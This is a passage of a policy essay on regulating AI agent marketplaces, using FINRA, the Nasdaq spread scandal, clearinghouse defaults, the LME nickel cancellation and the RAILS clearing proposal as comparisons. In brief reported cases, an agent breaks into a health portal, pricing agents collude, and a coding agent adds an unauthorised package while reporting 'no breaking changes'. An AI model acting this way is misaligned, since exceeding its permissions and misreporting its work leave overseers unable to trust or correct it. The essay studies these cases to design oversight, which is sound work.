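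The venue's own prices are less of a problem. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a genuine joint venture does not commit illegal price-fixing merely by setting prices for its own products. So a joint marketplace could choose its commission, though a court might still weigh the effects if the marketplace became dominant. The owners could not use the marketplace's meetings to coordinate prices for products they sell separately.

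Information passing between owners is a bigger danger in a marketplace than in a protocol body, because a marketplace's operator sees every bid. If the owners' sales teams could read the bids, competitors could use the venue to share prices. The marketplace would need its own staff, who did not report to any owner's sales team, and the owners should receive only totals too old or too general to reveal a rival's prices.

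Congress has reduced the legal risk for some joint bodies. Under a 2004 law, courts must apply the rule of reason to the standard-setting work of organisations that are open and balanced, follow due process, offer appeals and decide by consensus. If such an organisation notifies the authorities, it is liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. Companies don't get this protection merely by being members. It might also be hard to prove that an organisation is balanced if eight companies hold eight of its nine board seats.

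The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set a similar test. An agreement on standards is normally lawful if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can access it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The guidelines also call for objective and non-discriminatory rules for allocating votes. MCP and A2A do well on access and voluntary adoption, but a fixed group of eight is harder to reconcile with unrestricted participation. A body that fails the test can still be lawful, but it has to justify its effects on competition case by case.

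These laws mostly provide a remedy only after the damage is done. Hydrolevel's competitors obtained their letter in 1971, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1982. Indian Head waited eight years after the packed vote for its ruling. If a server supplier's agent failed a rigged test, the supplier would need a remedy within days. A joint venue's own rules would therefore have to provide one, granted by someone the venue's owners could not dismiss.

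## Would an industry regulator on the model of FINRA do better?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. It writes rules for its members and can punish those who break them, and its members cannot easily dismiss it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body for AI modelled on FINRA, but without a government agency supervising it.

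### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It has about 3,200 member firms, with more than 600,000 brokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, whereas a company that dislikes the Agentic AI Foundation's rules can stay out.

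FINRA drafts its own rules but usually must file significant ones with the SEC, which publishes each draft, collects comments and then approves or rejects it. The decision normally takes 45 days from publication and can take up to 240. If a similar body for agent marketplaces proposed a safety certificate that only its largest members could obtain, their competitors could object publicly before the rule took effect, and an agency with no product of its own would decide whether to approve it.

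FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand records and testimony, and can expel a firm for refusing. If its enforcement staff accuse a broker of misconduct, a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry usually hears the case. The panel can impose fines, suspensions or expulsion. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

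Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC suspends most penalties but not an expulsion, so a brokerage could close before the SEC looked at its case. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A supplier suspended from an agent marketplace would have the same problem, and could lose its customers in days.

People from outside the industry outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of the industry members: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. A big bank therefore can't buy extra seats by paying more. Member firms cover FINRA's costs, which exceed $1 billion a year, mainly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's policy keeps fines out of its operating budget, so it has less reason to fine firms to raise money.

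Public status also protects FINRA from lawsuits by the people it regulates. Hydrolevel could sue the engineers' society for damages over its letter about boilers, but American courts give self-regulatory organisations immunity from such claims when they act as regulators. A firm that FINRA wrongly suspends has to rely on the appeals, so they need to be quick and fair.

Even with all these powers, FINRA misses misconduct. Its own 2009 review found that its predecessor, NASD, had received warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. Staff hesitated partly because they doubted that the offshore bank deposits Stanford sold counted as securities. A regulator tends to overlook misconduct outside its remit, which is a particular danger for a body that exists to test models.

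### The Nasdaq quote scandal

FINRA's independence from the markets it watches owes a lot to a scandal in the 1990s. NASD then regulated brokers and owned Nasdaq, an electronic market where competing dealers posted their buying and selling prices for each stock. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is income for dealers and a cost for investors. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest normal spread was 12.5 cents.

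In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers had used all the eighths equally, half their quotes would have ended in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. For 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple, Christie and Schultz found almost no such quotes. Dealers who use only even eighths can't have a spread below 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250 to the spread, when a spread of one eighth would have cost $125.

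Similar stocks on the New York and American stock exchanges traded at odd eighths all the time, so rounding prices to quarters to make bargaining simpler didn't explain the gap. Differences in trading activity didn't explain it either. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding, but quotes alone could not prove it.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994, months before its formal publication. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and the average spread on those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. In a second paper, Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Intel had changed together. That was hard to explain if each dealer had been rounding for convenience.

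The Justice Department and the SEC then obtained recordings of traders' telephone calls. The department sued 24 dealer firms in July 1996 and settled with them the same day. The firms agreed to stop the practice and to have compliance staff listen to samples of their traders' calls.

The SEC's report on NASD, which followed in August, found that dealers had harassed or refused to trade with competitors who narrowed the spread. NASD had seen signs of this by 1990 but had not acted. The SEC also found that NASD had used its powers against firms the dealers disliked, whose customers profited when a dealer was slow to update a price. NASD had concentrated inspections on these firms and made it harder for similar ones to join. The operator of an agent marketplace could abuse admission and surveillance in the same ways, and NASD did so for years despite having an honest purpose and a public supervisor.

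NASD accepted a censure without admitting the findings and promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. NASD had already put its regulatory staff and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries in early 1996, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. It sold its shares in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006.

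Outside professors made the discovery using public data. NASD had better data, trained inspectors and the right to demand documents, but the professors, unlike NASD, did not have to please dealers. They could do the work because Nasdaq displayed every dealer's quotes and researchers could obtain the old ones. An agent marketplace that answers each buyer privately would have to publish a record of offers and sales, with names removed, before outsiders could study it in a similar way.

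Publishing the record immediately could help sellers collude, because the pricing agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment colluded more when each could see its rival's full price history. Publishing it some months later would make it less useful to sellers and still let researchers find a pattern that had lasted for years. Outsiders also needed the government's help to learn why dealers avoided odd eighths. Investigators of pricing agents may have no telephone calls to listen to, so the prices might be the only evidence.

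### When exchanges became companies

Separating Nasdaq from its regulator dealt with the influence of dealers, but by then another conflict was growing. Brokers had traditionally owned exchanges as members of a kind of club. Starting with Stockholm in 1993, many exchanges became ordinary companies with outside shareholders, a change called demutualisation. London and Nasdaq began demutualising in 2000, and the New York Stock Exchange did so in 2006. Exchanges wanted money for electronic trading, and members who earned their living on the trading floor were slow to approve replacing it.

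An exchange's shareholders have less reason than brokers to protect a cosy practice such as the 25-cent spread. But shareholders earn money when people trade and when companies list their shares, while inspectors cost money and can drive away customers. Suppose a trading firm pays an exchange $5 million a year in fees and its trading looks manipulative. A thorough investigation would take up staff time and might lose the exchange the $5 million. Neglect isn't always profitable, because an exchange needs a reputation for honesty to attract investors, but it would lose the fees immediately, while damage to its reputation usually takes longer.

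The New York Stock Exchange responded by moving its regulators into a non-profit subsidiary with a separate board, and FINRA took over much of their work in 2007. Several exchanges now pay FINRA to watch for manipulation in their markets, so it can compare trading across competing venues more easily than any single exchange can. But the exchanges can take the work back, as New York did with some of it in 2016. The SEC still holds each exchange responsible for its own market, even when FINRA monitors it.

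Australia shows how awkward the conflict can become. In 1998 the Australian Stock Exchange became a company and listed its shares on its own market, so the government's securities regulator had to check whether the exchange obeyed its own listing rules. A year later the exchange and Computershare, a listed company it supervised, both wanted to take over the Sydney Futures Exchange. In 2010 the government moved supervision of trading to its own regulator while preparing to let a second exchange compete with the first.

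A marketplace that several AI developers founded could go the same way. If they later sold it to investors to pay for expansion, the developers would no longer control the ranking, but the new owners would want commission from whichever agents brought the most trade. LMArena's move from a university project to a company that sells services to developers was a smaller change of this kind. A founding charter could keep the disputes staff and auditors in a separate non-profit body, so that a later sale of the marketplace wouldn't include them.

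### The Hassabis proposal and the Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants to apply FINRA's model to AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a federally supervised standards body to test the most capable AI models. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", wherever its developer was based. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and attempts by the model to deceive people. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger warranted one.

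Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source software. The essay doesn't give their share of the seats, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview, reports that independent members would have a majority and that Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. The two disagree mainly about whether an industry body or the government should hold that power.

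OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were soon discussing a joint body. Their talks began before Amodei publicly called for shared testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

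Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

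| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take part | Nearly all US securities brokers must join | Voluntary at first, later a condition of selling frontier models in the US | None in law |
| Public oversight | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight, details open | None |
| Main work | Inspecting firms, watching trading, settling disputes | Testing models before release | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
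| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Not described | Not announced |
| Board | Outsiders outnumber industry members | Majority independent, according to Axios | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |

Like FINRA, the planned Authority is private and wants to set standards, but so far it lacks most of what lets FINRA discipline an unwilling member. In 1990, NASD had compulsory membership and a public supervisor, and it still ignored its dealers' spreads. A voluntary body founded by the companies it tests would need unusually independent staff to do better.

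Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those labs and so has an interest in the dispute, but its complaint about who writes the rules is reasonable. The regulator's founders might want lenient rules on incident reporting, for example. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian health portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September. Days later, the company left the case off a list of incidents published alongside its reporting protocol.

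The lack of public oversight also creates a legal risk for the founders. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private wires to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms a hearing, and refused to tell their owner why. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law and that the exchange's duty to regulate itself didn't excuse it, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. If the Authority refused to certify a competitor's model, or the founders agreed through it to slow down, the founders could face a similar claim and would have no public agency's approval to cite in their defense.

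There is still a case for starting without the government. Brokers first regulated themselves under an industry code in 1933, and Congress created the legal basis for NASD five years later. If an Authority developed good tests and hired skilled staff, a later law could build on its work. The precedent is imperfect because the 1933 code was part of a federal recovery programme, and Congress acted after a stock market crash had discredited the industry's earlier practices.

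### The White House accord

While the three companies planned their own body, the US government settled for voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch, according to Görgen, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. The accord therefore doesn't cover Amazon, whose store has been the main site of disputes over shopping agents.

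*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to enter other computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the problems get fixed.

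The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. Görgen objects that no public authority receives them or can impose penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which is close to the planned Authority's job. At the start of October, Görgen found it unclear whether the two efforts would merge.

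The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has experience supervising FINRA because he led the SEC from 2017 to 2020. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies only "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

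An outside auditor can find faults that a company's own staff overlooked or preferred not to report. But the company chooses the auditor, pays for the work and receives the results, whereas a brokerage can't choose its FINRA inspector. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Bogen wants common ways of measuring, a channel for telling affected outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The accord asks companies to fix problems but lets each company's board decide whether it has done so.

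### What it would take to supervise venues

Both the Authority and the accord deal with models, but a venue's operator can cheat even when the models have passed every test. In the server purchase, both agents might run on certified models and the deal would still exceed the corrected limit. Tests before release can't detect a marketplace holding one supplier's messages for two seconds or putting its own agent first, because the operator makes those choices after the models are released.

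In the securities industry, the nearest equivalent of an agent marketplace is a stock exchange. Exchanges register with the SEC and answer to it directly, while FINRA's members are the brokers who trade on them. A body that wanted to license agent venues would need authority over operators such as Amazon and Shopify, which three model developers can't create by agreeing among themselves. A law would have to define a venue, require its operator to register, and name a public agency to approve the rules. It should probably exempt small venues, since a discussion site a few weeks old could not pay for regular inspections.

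The regulator would also need records from inside the venue. In 2012, after the flash crash of 2010, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single database that follows every order for American shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation. The database was not fully working until 2024, after long arguments over cost and privacy. An agent regulator could start with much less, because records of message times, offer order and suspensions would be enough to check for much of the favouritism described earlier. Operators would have to keep these records in a common format so that one team of inspectors could compare several venues.

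Disciplinary cases would have to be resolved faster than they are for brokers, whose cases can take years to go through every appeal. Someone would need the power to restore a supplier's listing while its case continues. The regulator could keep emergency suspensions short and require a hearing to extend them, and the public agency could hear the last appeal before the courts.

The Authority could help before any such law exists. If it certifies auditors for models, it could also certify auditors who can read a marketplace's logs, and its incident reports could cover failures between agents as well as failures of a single model. Its founders might even make certification nearly compulsory. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of the agents that shop online, they could keep those agents away from any marketplace that refused an audit. That would put pressure on an owner like Amazon,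 but a court might treat it as an illegal boycott. It would also give Google a say in which of its competitors' marketplaces could stay in business.

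## What do clearinghouses teach about losses and emergencies?

A regulator can fine a supplier that takes payment and delivers nothing, but the fine doesn't refund the buyer. If the supplier has no money left, someone else has to absorb the loss. Financial markets give this job to clearinghouses, which have long dealt with traders who can't pay and markets that have to suspend trading.

Before London had a clearinghouse, each bank sent clerks to all the others every day to settle the cheques that banks held on one another. In the 1770s the clerks started meeting at the Five Bells, a tavern on Lombard Street, to save walking by exchanging cheques in one place. This became London's first clearinghouse. In *Trust at Machine Speed*, Chiu uses this history to argue that AI agents need their own clearinghouse.

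Meeting in one place also let banks set debts off against each other, which is called netting. Suppose bank A owes B £100, B owes C £90, and C owes A £80. Paying every debt in full would take £270. But overall, A owes only £20, and B and C are each due £10. A can settle all three debts by paying B and C £10 each.

Netting also limits the damage if A fails. B and C lose £10 each, whereas without netting B would be waiting for £100 and might be unable to pay C.

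An ordinary marketplace would gain less from netting, because most participants mainly buy or mainly sell. If 50 buyers each dealt with 50 sellers, a clearinghouse could replace 2,500 payments with 100, one from each buyer and one to each seller, but the total amount buyers paid would stay the same. Netting would save more among agents that hire one another, since each would both owe and be owed money.

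### How a modern clearinghouse spreads a loss

At the Five Bells, B and C still bore the loss if A failed. A modern clearinghouse takes on that risk by becoming the counterparty to both sides. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes how the clearinghouse LME Clear does this at the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals. LME Clear is the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, so if one trader fails, the trader on the other side still gets what it is owed under the contract.

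The clearinghouse protects itself by collecting collateral, called margin, from its members. Suppose a member has promised to deliver 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $30,000 a tonne. If the price rises to $35,000, the member stands to lose $5 million, and LME Clear will ask for more margin in case the member can't pay. Members normally have an hour to meet a margin call made during the day.

If a member doesn't pay, the clearinghouse takes over its trades and sells or closes them. Any loss comes first out of that member's collateral, then usually out of some of the clearinghouse's own capital, and then out of a fund that all members pay into.

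Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden had to use all three in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September the gap between them widened by 17 times the average of earlier sessions, according to *Deconstructing default*, an article from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Aas couldn't meet the margin call, and Nasdaq declared a default the next morning. It then auctioned his trades to other members, and the loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million.

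| Source of money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's collateral | Not disclosed | All of it |
| Nasdaq Clearing's own capital, first layer | €7 million | €7 million |
| Other members' fund for commodities | €166 million | €107 million |
| More Nasdaq capital and a general members' fund | In reserve | Nothing |

The system worked in that everyone Nasdaq owed was paid. But the other members bore 94% of the loss, although Nasdaq had set the margin. Buli (2021) reports in *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* that these members also had two business days to refill the fund or face default themselves. They refilled it by 17 September. A similar fund for an agent marketplace could include small suppliers, who would find a sudden bill much harder to pay.

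Aas's margin looks too low in hindsight. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, explains that Nasdaq had given Aas a 50% margin discount because it assumed the two electricity prices would keep moving together. Nasdaq also required no extra margin for the size of the position, even though Aas held a large share of a shrinking market and the trades would be expensive to sell quickly. BIS couldn't establish why, but it cites a suggestion that clearinghouses sometimes set margins low to compete for business.

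The comparison with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, shows how much concentration matters. Lehman's interest-rate contracts at its London clearinghouse had a face value of $9 trillion, but closing them used only about a third of the bank's collateral because the contracts were fairly balanced and belonged to an even larger market with plenty of buyers.

Nasdaq may also have made the loss worse by inviting only four members to bid. *The aftershocks of Einar Aas*, an article on Risk.net, reports criticism that the closed auction let them buy at a deep discount. Nasdaq seems to have had a reasonable aim, to keep the news from moving the market, but the members who paid for the discount had no say in it. In January 2021 Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor over deficiencies that the default exposed.

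### Strict entry or more business?

Members who share losses have good reason to be careful about whom they admit, but they can also use that reason to keep out competitors. London's private bankers refused to admit the new joint-stock banks, which had many shareholders instead of a few partners, to their clearinghouse until 1854. By then the largest of those banks had been in business for twenty years.

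Owners with outside shareholders have the opposite incentive. Suppose a risky trader applies to join a clearinghouse and would pay $1 million a year in fees. The trader has a 2% chance each year of defaulting with a loss of $100 million beyond its collateral, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. If losses are split as they were at Nasdaq, the shareholders can expect to lose about $120,000 a year and will want to admit the trader. The other members can expect to lose about $1.9 million a year and will want to refuse.

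The members would be right about that trader. But suppose the next applicant is very safe and would take $3 million of business a year from existing members. The members then have a reason to refuse it, though the shareholders would rightly accept it. Neither kind of owner reliably chooses well, and an outsider will find it hard to tell prudence from protectionism because the members will say they are worried about risk in either case.

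American regulators tried to address this after the financial crisis, when Congress required many swaps to go through clearinghouses. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. A few large banks dominated the swaps business, and some feared they would also control who could clear. In October 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed to let each clearinghouse choose between two limits. The first capped each member at 20% of the votes, and members and large financial firms together at 40%. The second capped each member or large financial firm at 5% but set no combined limit. The SEC proposed similar rules for the clearinghouses it supervised.

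The combined limit matters because eight AI developers could each own an eighth of a clearinghouse, which is below 20%, and together own all of it. The 5% option has a similar weakness, since twenty firms with a shared interest could still own everything.

Neither agency adopted the caps. Opponents had argued that the caps would cut clearinghouses off from the firms with the most capital and the most knowledge of the risks. The CFTC instead regulated entry directly. In 2011 it required fair and open access and barred clearinghouses from demanding more than $50 million in capital from firms that wanted to clear swaps. The largest swaps clearinghouse, in London, had been asking for $5 billion in capital and a $1 trillion portfolio of existing swaps, which only the biggest dealers had.

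International standards took a similar approach. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which committees of central banks and securities regulators published in 2012, don't prescribe an owner. They call for entry rules that are public, objective, based on risk and no stricter than the risk requires, and for governance that supports the public interest as well as the owners' aims. European law also requires each clearinghouse to have an advisory risk committee made up of members, their clients and independent directors, with no group holding a majority.

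An agent marketplace could copy much of this. It could require suppliers to be able to cover a $20,000 refund, with cash or insurance, since that rule is based on risk. Requiring them to have already handled a million transactions would be more like the $1 trillion portfolio requirement. The companies that pay into a loss fund should have a say in how much collateral everyone posts, but shouldn't vote on a competitor's application.

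### The nickel trades of March 2022

A clearinghouse can also be why a market has to stop. On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades that buyers and sellers had validly agreed. The company that runs Hong Kong's stock exchange had bought the LME from its members ten years earlier, and it also owns the LME's clearinghouse, LME Clear.

Nickel prices had been rising since Russia invaded Ukraine in February. On 7 March they rose 69%, to about $48,000 a tonne. Several large traders, including the Chinese metals group Tsingshan, had short positions, meaning they had promised to sell nickel in future at prices agreed earlier. As prices rose, these traders faced margin calls and had to buy nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. LME Clear called for about $7 billion in margin that day, and three members missed the first deadline.

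The price doubled again overnight, to more than $101,000 at 6.08 a.m. The LME had automatic price bands, which rejected any trade too far from recent prices until the trader confirmed it was genuine. Staff had switched the bands off at about 4.49 a.m. because the trades were genuine.

The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5.30 and decided within twenty minutes that the market was disorderly. At 7.24 LME Clear's head of market risk circulated an estimate that members would have to find another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. At least five members were expected to default. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8.15, and about 25 executives then discussed what to do about the night's trades.

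They could have let the trades stand and collected margin at either the new prices or the previous day's. At the new prices, the clearinghouse would have had to buy nickel on behalf of any defaulting short sellers when the market reopened. That would have pushed prices up and caused more defaults, in what LME Clear's chief executive called a "death spiral". At the previous day's price, LME Clear would have been short of collateral on contracts worth twice as much. Changing the prices of the trades would have imposed deals that nobody had agreed to. So Chamberlain cancelled the trades. He cancelled every nickel trade since midnight because no one could say when the market had become disorderly. The LME announced the cancellation at 12.05 and kept the nickel market closed until 16 March.

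The hedge fund Elliott, which had sold nickel during the night, sued, saying it had lost $456 million in profits. The trading firm Jane Street also sued, saying it had lost about $15 million.

### What the courts said about emergency powers

Elliott and Jane Street lost their High Court case against the London Metal Exchange (LME), *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), and Elliott lost again on appeal. The LME's rules said it could cancel a trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate". The rules bound traders only by contract, but the law also required the exchange to have the power to cancel trades in exceptional cases. The Court of Appeal held that the exchange didn't need to publish in advance the circumstances in which it would use this power. It thought exceptional circumstances were hard to define and that trying to define them might even be undesirable.

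Elliott also complained that nobody had asked for its views, while some members who were worried about margin calls had phoned Chamberlain, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. The appeal judges held that a court must decide for itself whether a procedure was fair, and that traders don't give up ordinary legal protection by signing the exchange's rules. But the LME's decision was urgent, and its suspension notice had warned that it might reverse trades. Elliott had nearly four hours to object, and the judges found nothing it could have said that would have changed the result.

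The judges also rejected the argument that the LME had acted to protect one group of traders. The cancellation helped those who had bought at the highest prices and hurt those who had sold to them, but the judges accepted that its purpose was to keep the whole market working. Their finding that the decision was lawful doesn't show that the LME had managed the risk well before 8 March, and there was good evidence that it hadn't.

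In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the FCA, fined the LME £9.2 million, its first fine for an exchange of this kind. Only fairly junior staff had been on duty between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. Their training covered mistaken trades and rogue algorithms, but no other causes of a disorderly market. They didn't alert senior managers as the price climbed, and switching off the bands let it climb faster.

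The LME has since set a daily limit that stops prices from moving more than 15% from the previous day's close, which would have stopped nickel at about $55,000 on 8 March. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the exchange's reply that the regulator had not found that the price bands could have prevented the crisis. That is fair, since the squeeze had begun days earlier and some of the short positions were in private deals outside the exchange. A limit gives an exchange time to find out what is wrong, but traders who need to close their positions are stuck while it applies.

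AI agents could go from normal trading to a crisis much faster than nickel traders did, so an agent marketplace can't wait for its chief executive to respond. Software should be able to pause trading at a threshold set in advance. Undoing a finished deal is a much bigger step, and a named person should have to approve it. As intermediate steps, the operator could withdraw offers that nobody has accepted yet, or hold the money for goods that haven't been shipped.

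European rules for algorithmic trading, which Britain kept after Brexit, are a better model for this than the LME's one-sentence power. They require trading venues to limit how many orders a member can send per second, and to be able to cut off a member and delete its unfilled orders. Venues must publish a cancellation policy covering timing, procedure and disputes. If a venue slows trading, it must treat members equally unless the measure is aimed at a particular one. Elliott argued that the LME had broken these rules, but the judges held that the rules didn't apply because Elliott's trades had been negotiated between offices. Agents' trades would nearly all be algorithmic in the everyday sense, although the rules cover only financial markets.

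An ordinary marketplace would also avoid much of the scrutiny the LME faced. Judges reviewed the nickel decision as they would a government body's, because the exchange has public duties. In return, the law protects it from paying damages for regulatory decisions unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. The appeal court accepted that Elliott's agreements were property, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains, but held that the power to cancel had limited that property from the start. A private operator could write an equally broad power into its terms without taking on public duties. Its participants should therefore insist on a contract that requires a real emergency, written reasons and a later review by someone the operator doesn't employ.

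### RAILS, a clearinghouse for agents' work

When an agent does a job, the dispute is often about whether it did the job at all, whereas nobody disputed how much nickel Elliott had sold or at what price. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), who work at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, propose a way to clear such transactions. They use "clearing" to mean deciding whether an agent did what it was asked, who is responsible if it didn't, and what payment should follow.

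In one example, a user tells a shopping agent to buy a 100-watt laptop charger for no more than $60, and the agent buys a 65-watt one for $45. The shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered and the payment is valid, so a card company sees nothing to refund, but the user has the wrong charger.

RAILS handles a transaction in four main steps. In the fuller example, a company hires a coding agent for $1,500 to fix a fault that charges customers twice.

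The first step is the obligation, a contract that software can read. It lists the task, what the agent may not do, how to judge success and how strong the evidence must be. The agent's side puts up $500 as collateral.

RAILS then grades the evidence by its source. The agent's own report ranks lowest, and the same report with a digital signature ranks slightly higher. A statement by an outside witness and a receipt from an uninvolved system, neither of which outranks the other, rank above both. Records from tamper-resistant hardware rank higher still, and mathematical proof ranks highest. For this job, the parties require records from tamper-resistant hardware before any of the fee is released.

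Several checkers then make the decision. The agent has fixed the fault but also added an outside software package without permission, and it reports "no breaking changes". An AI judge accepts the report and passes the work. RAILS ignores that vote because the judge relied on evidence below the agreed minimum. A human reviewer misses the package too, but a simple automatic check finds it.

Under the decision, the agent's side gets $1,300 and the customer keeps $200 for the cost of removing the package. The $500 stays locked for 24 hours in case anyone appeals.

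The example doesn't fully explain the decision step. The default rule is a majority vote weighted by each checker's record, but four of the five remaining checkers passed the work, and the one that failed it still decided whether the agent had broken the rules. That result seems right, but it needs a further rule about when a single objection is enough, and whoever writes that rule will decide many disputes in advance.

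De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the idea on 180 invented cases. When nine AI models judged alone, with only the agent's report as evidence, they approved between 0% and 96.7% of defective work. RAILS approved none because it does not settle on such weak evidence, a rule that also blocks honest work. In a separate simulation, a fixed high standard of evidence let no jobs through, while a standard that rose with the money at stake let through 40.7%.

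The guarantee that RAILS will never release significant money on evidence below the agreed minimum is also narrower than it sounds. The system's designers acknowledge that it follows almost directly from how they defined the system. It holds only if the evidence is graded correctly and the checkers are honest about what they relied on. In the server purchase, a checker that looked only at the buyer's original signed permission would have approved the deal, because the figure in it was $20,000.

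### Who would run it, and with what collateral?

RAILS doesn't specify who would operate it, register the checkers, approve standard contracts, or hear complaints about an agent's record. It describes the clearing function as neutral, in contrast to systems in which the evaluator earns a fee. But a clearing service needs income, and Evolutionairy AI's plans would give it other interests. It intends to publish ratings of leading AI models, which could affect how much weight is given to checkers built on each model. The same organisation could then rate a developer's model, weigh that model's judgments, and rule on work done by the developer's agents. It would be safer for different organisations to do these jobs.

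RAILS would also decide how much collateral an agent must post and when to seize it, while payment companies would hold the funds and arrange any shared pool for losses. This makes the service cheaper to start, but it removes a financial incentive to require enough collateral. Nasdaq lost only €7 million through its low margins, and a clearing body with no capital at risk would lose nothing. Such a body should probably have to pay the first part of any loss that the collateral it requires doesn't cover.

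An agent has nothing of its own to pledge, so its principal or developer would have to provide the collateral. Cash is simplest. Insurance or a bank guarantee would tie up less money, and fees the agent has earned but not yet received could also serve. RAILS keeps a record of each agent's past performance, which may encourage good work but won't compensate a buyer for a loss. For the riskiest jobs, RAILS calls for full collateral, which a large developer could afford much more easily than a small one. A sensible safety rule could therefore have the same effect as the old $5 billion requirement.

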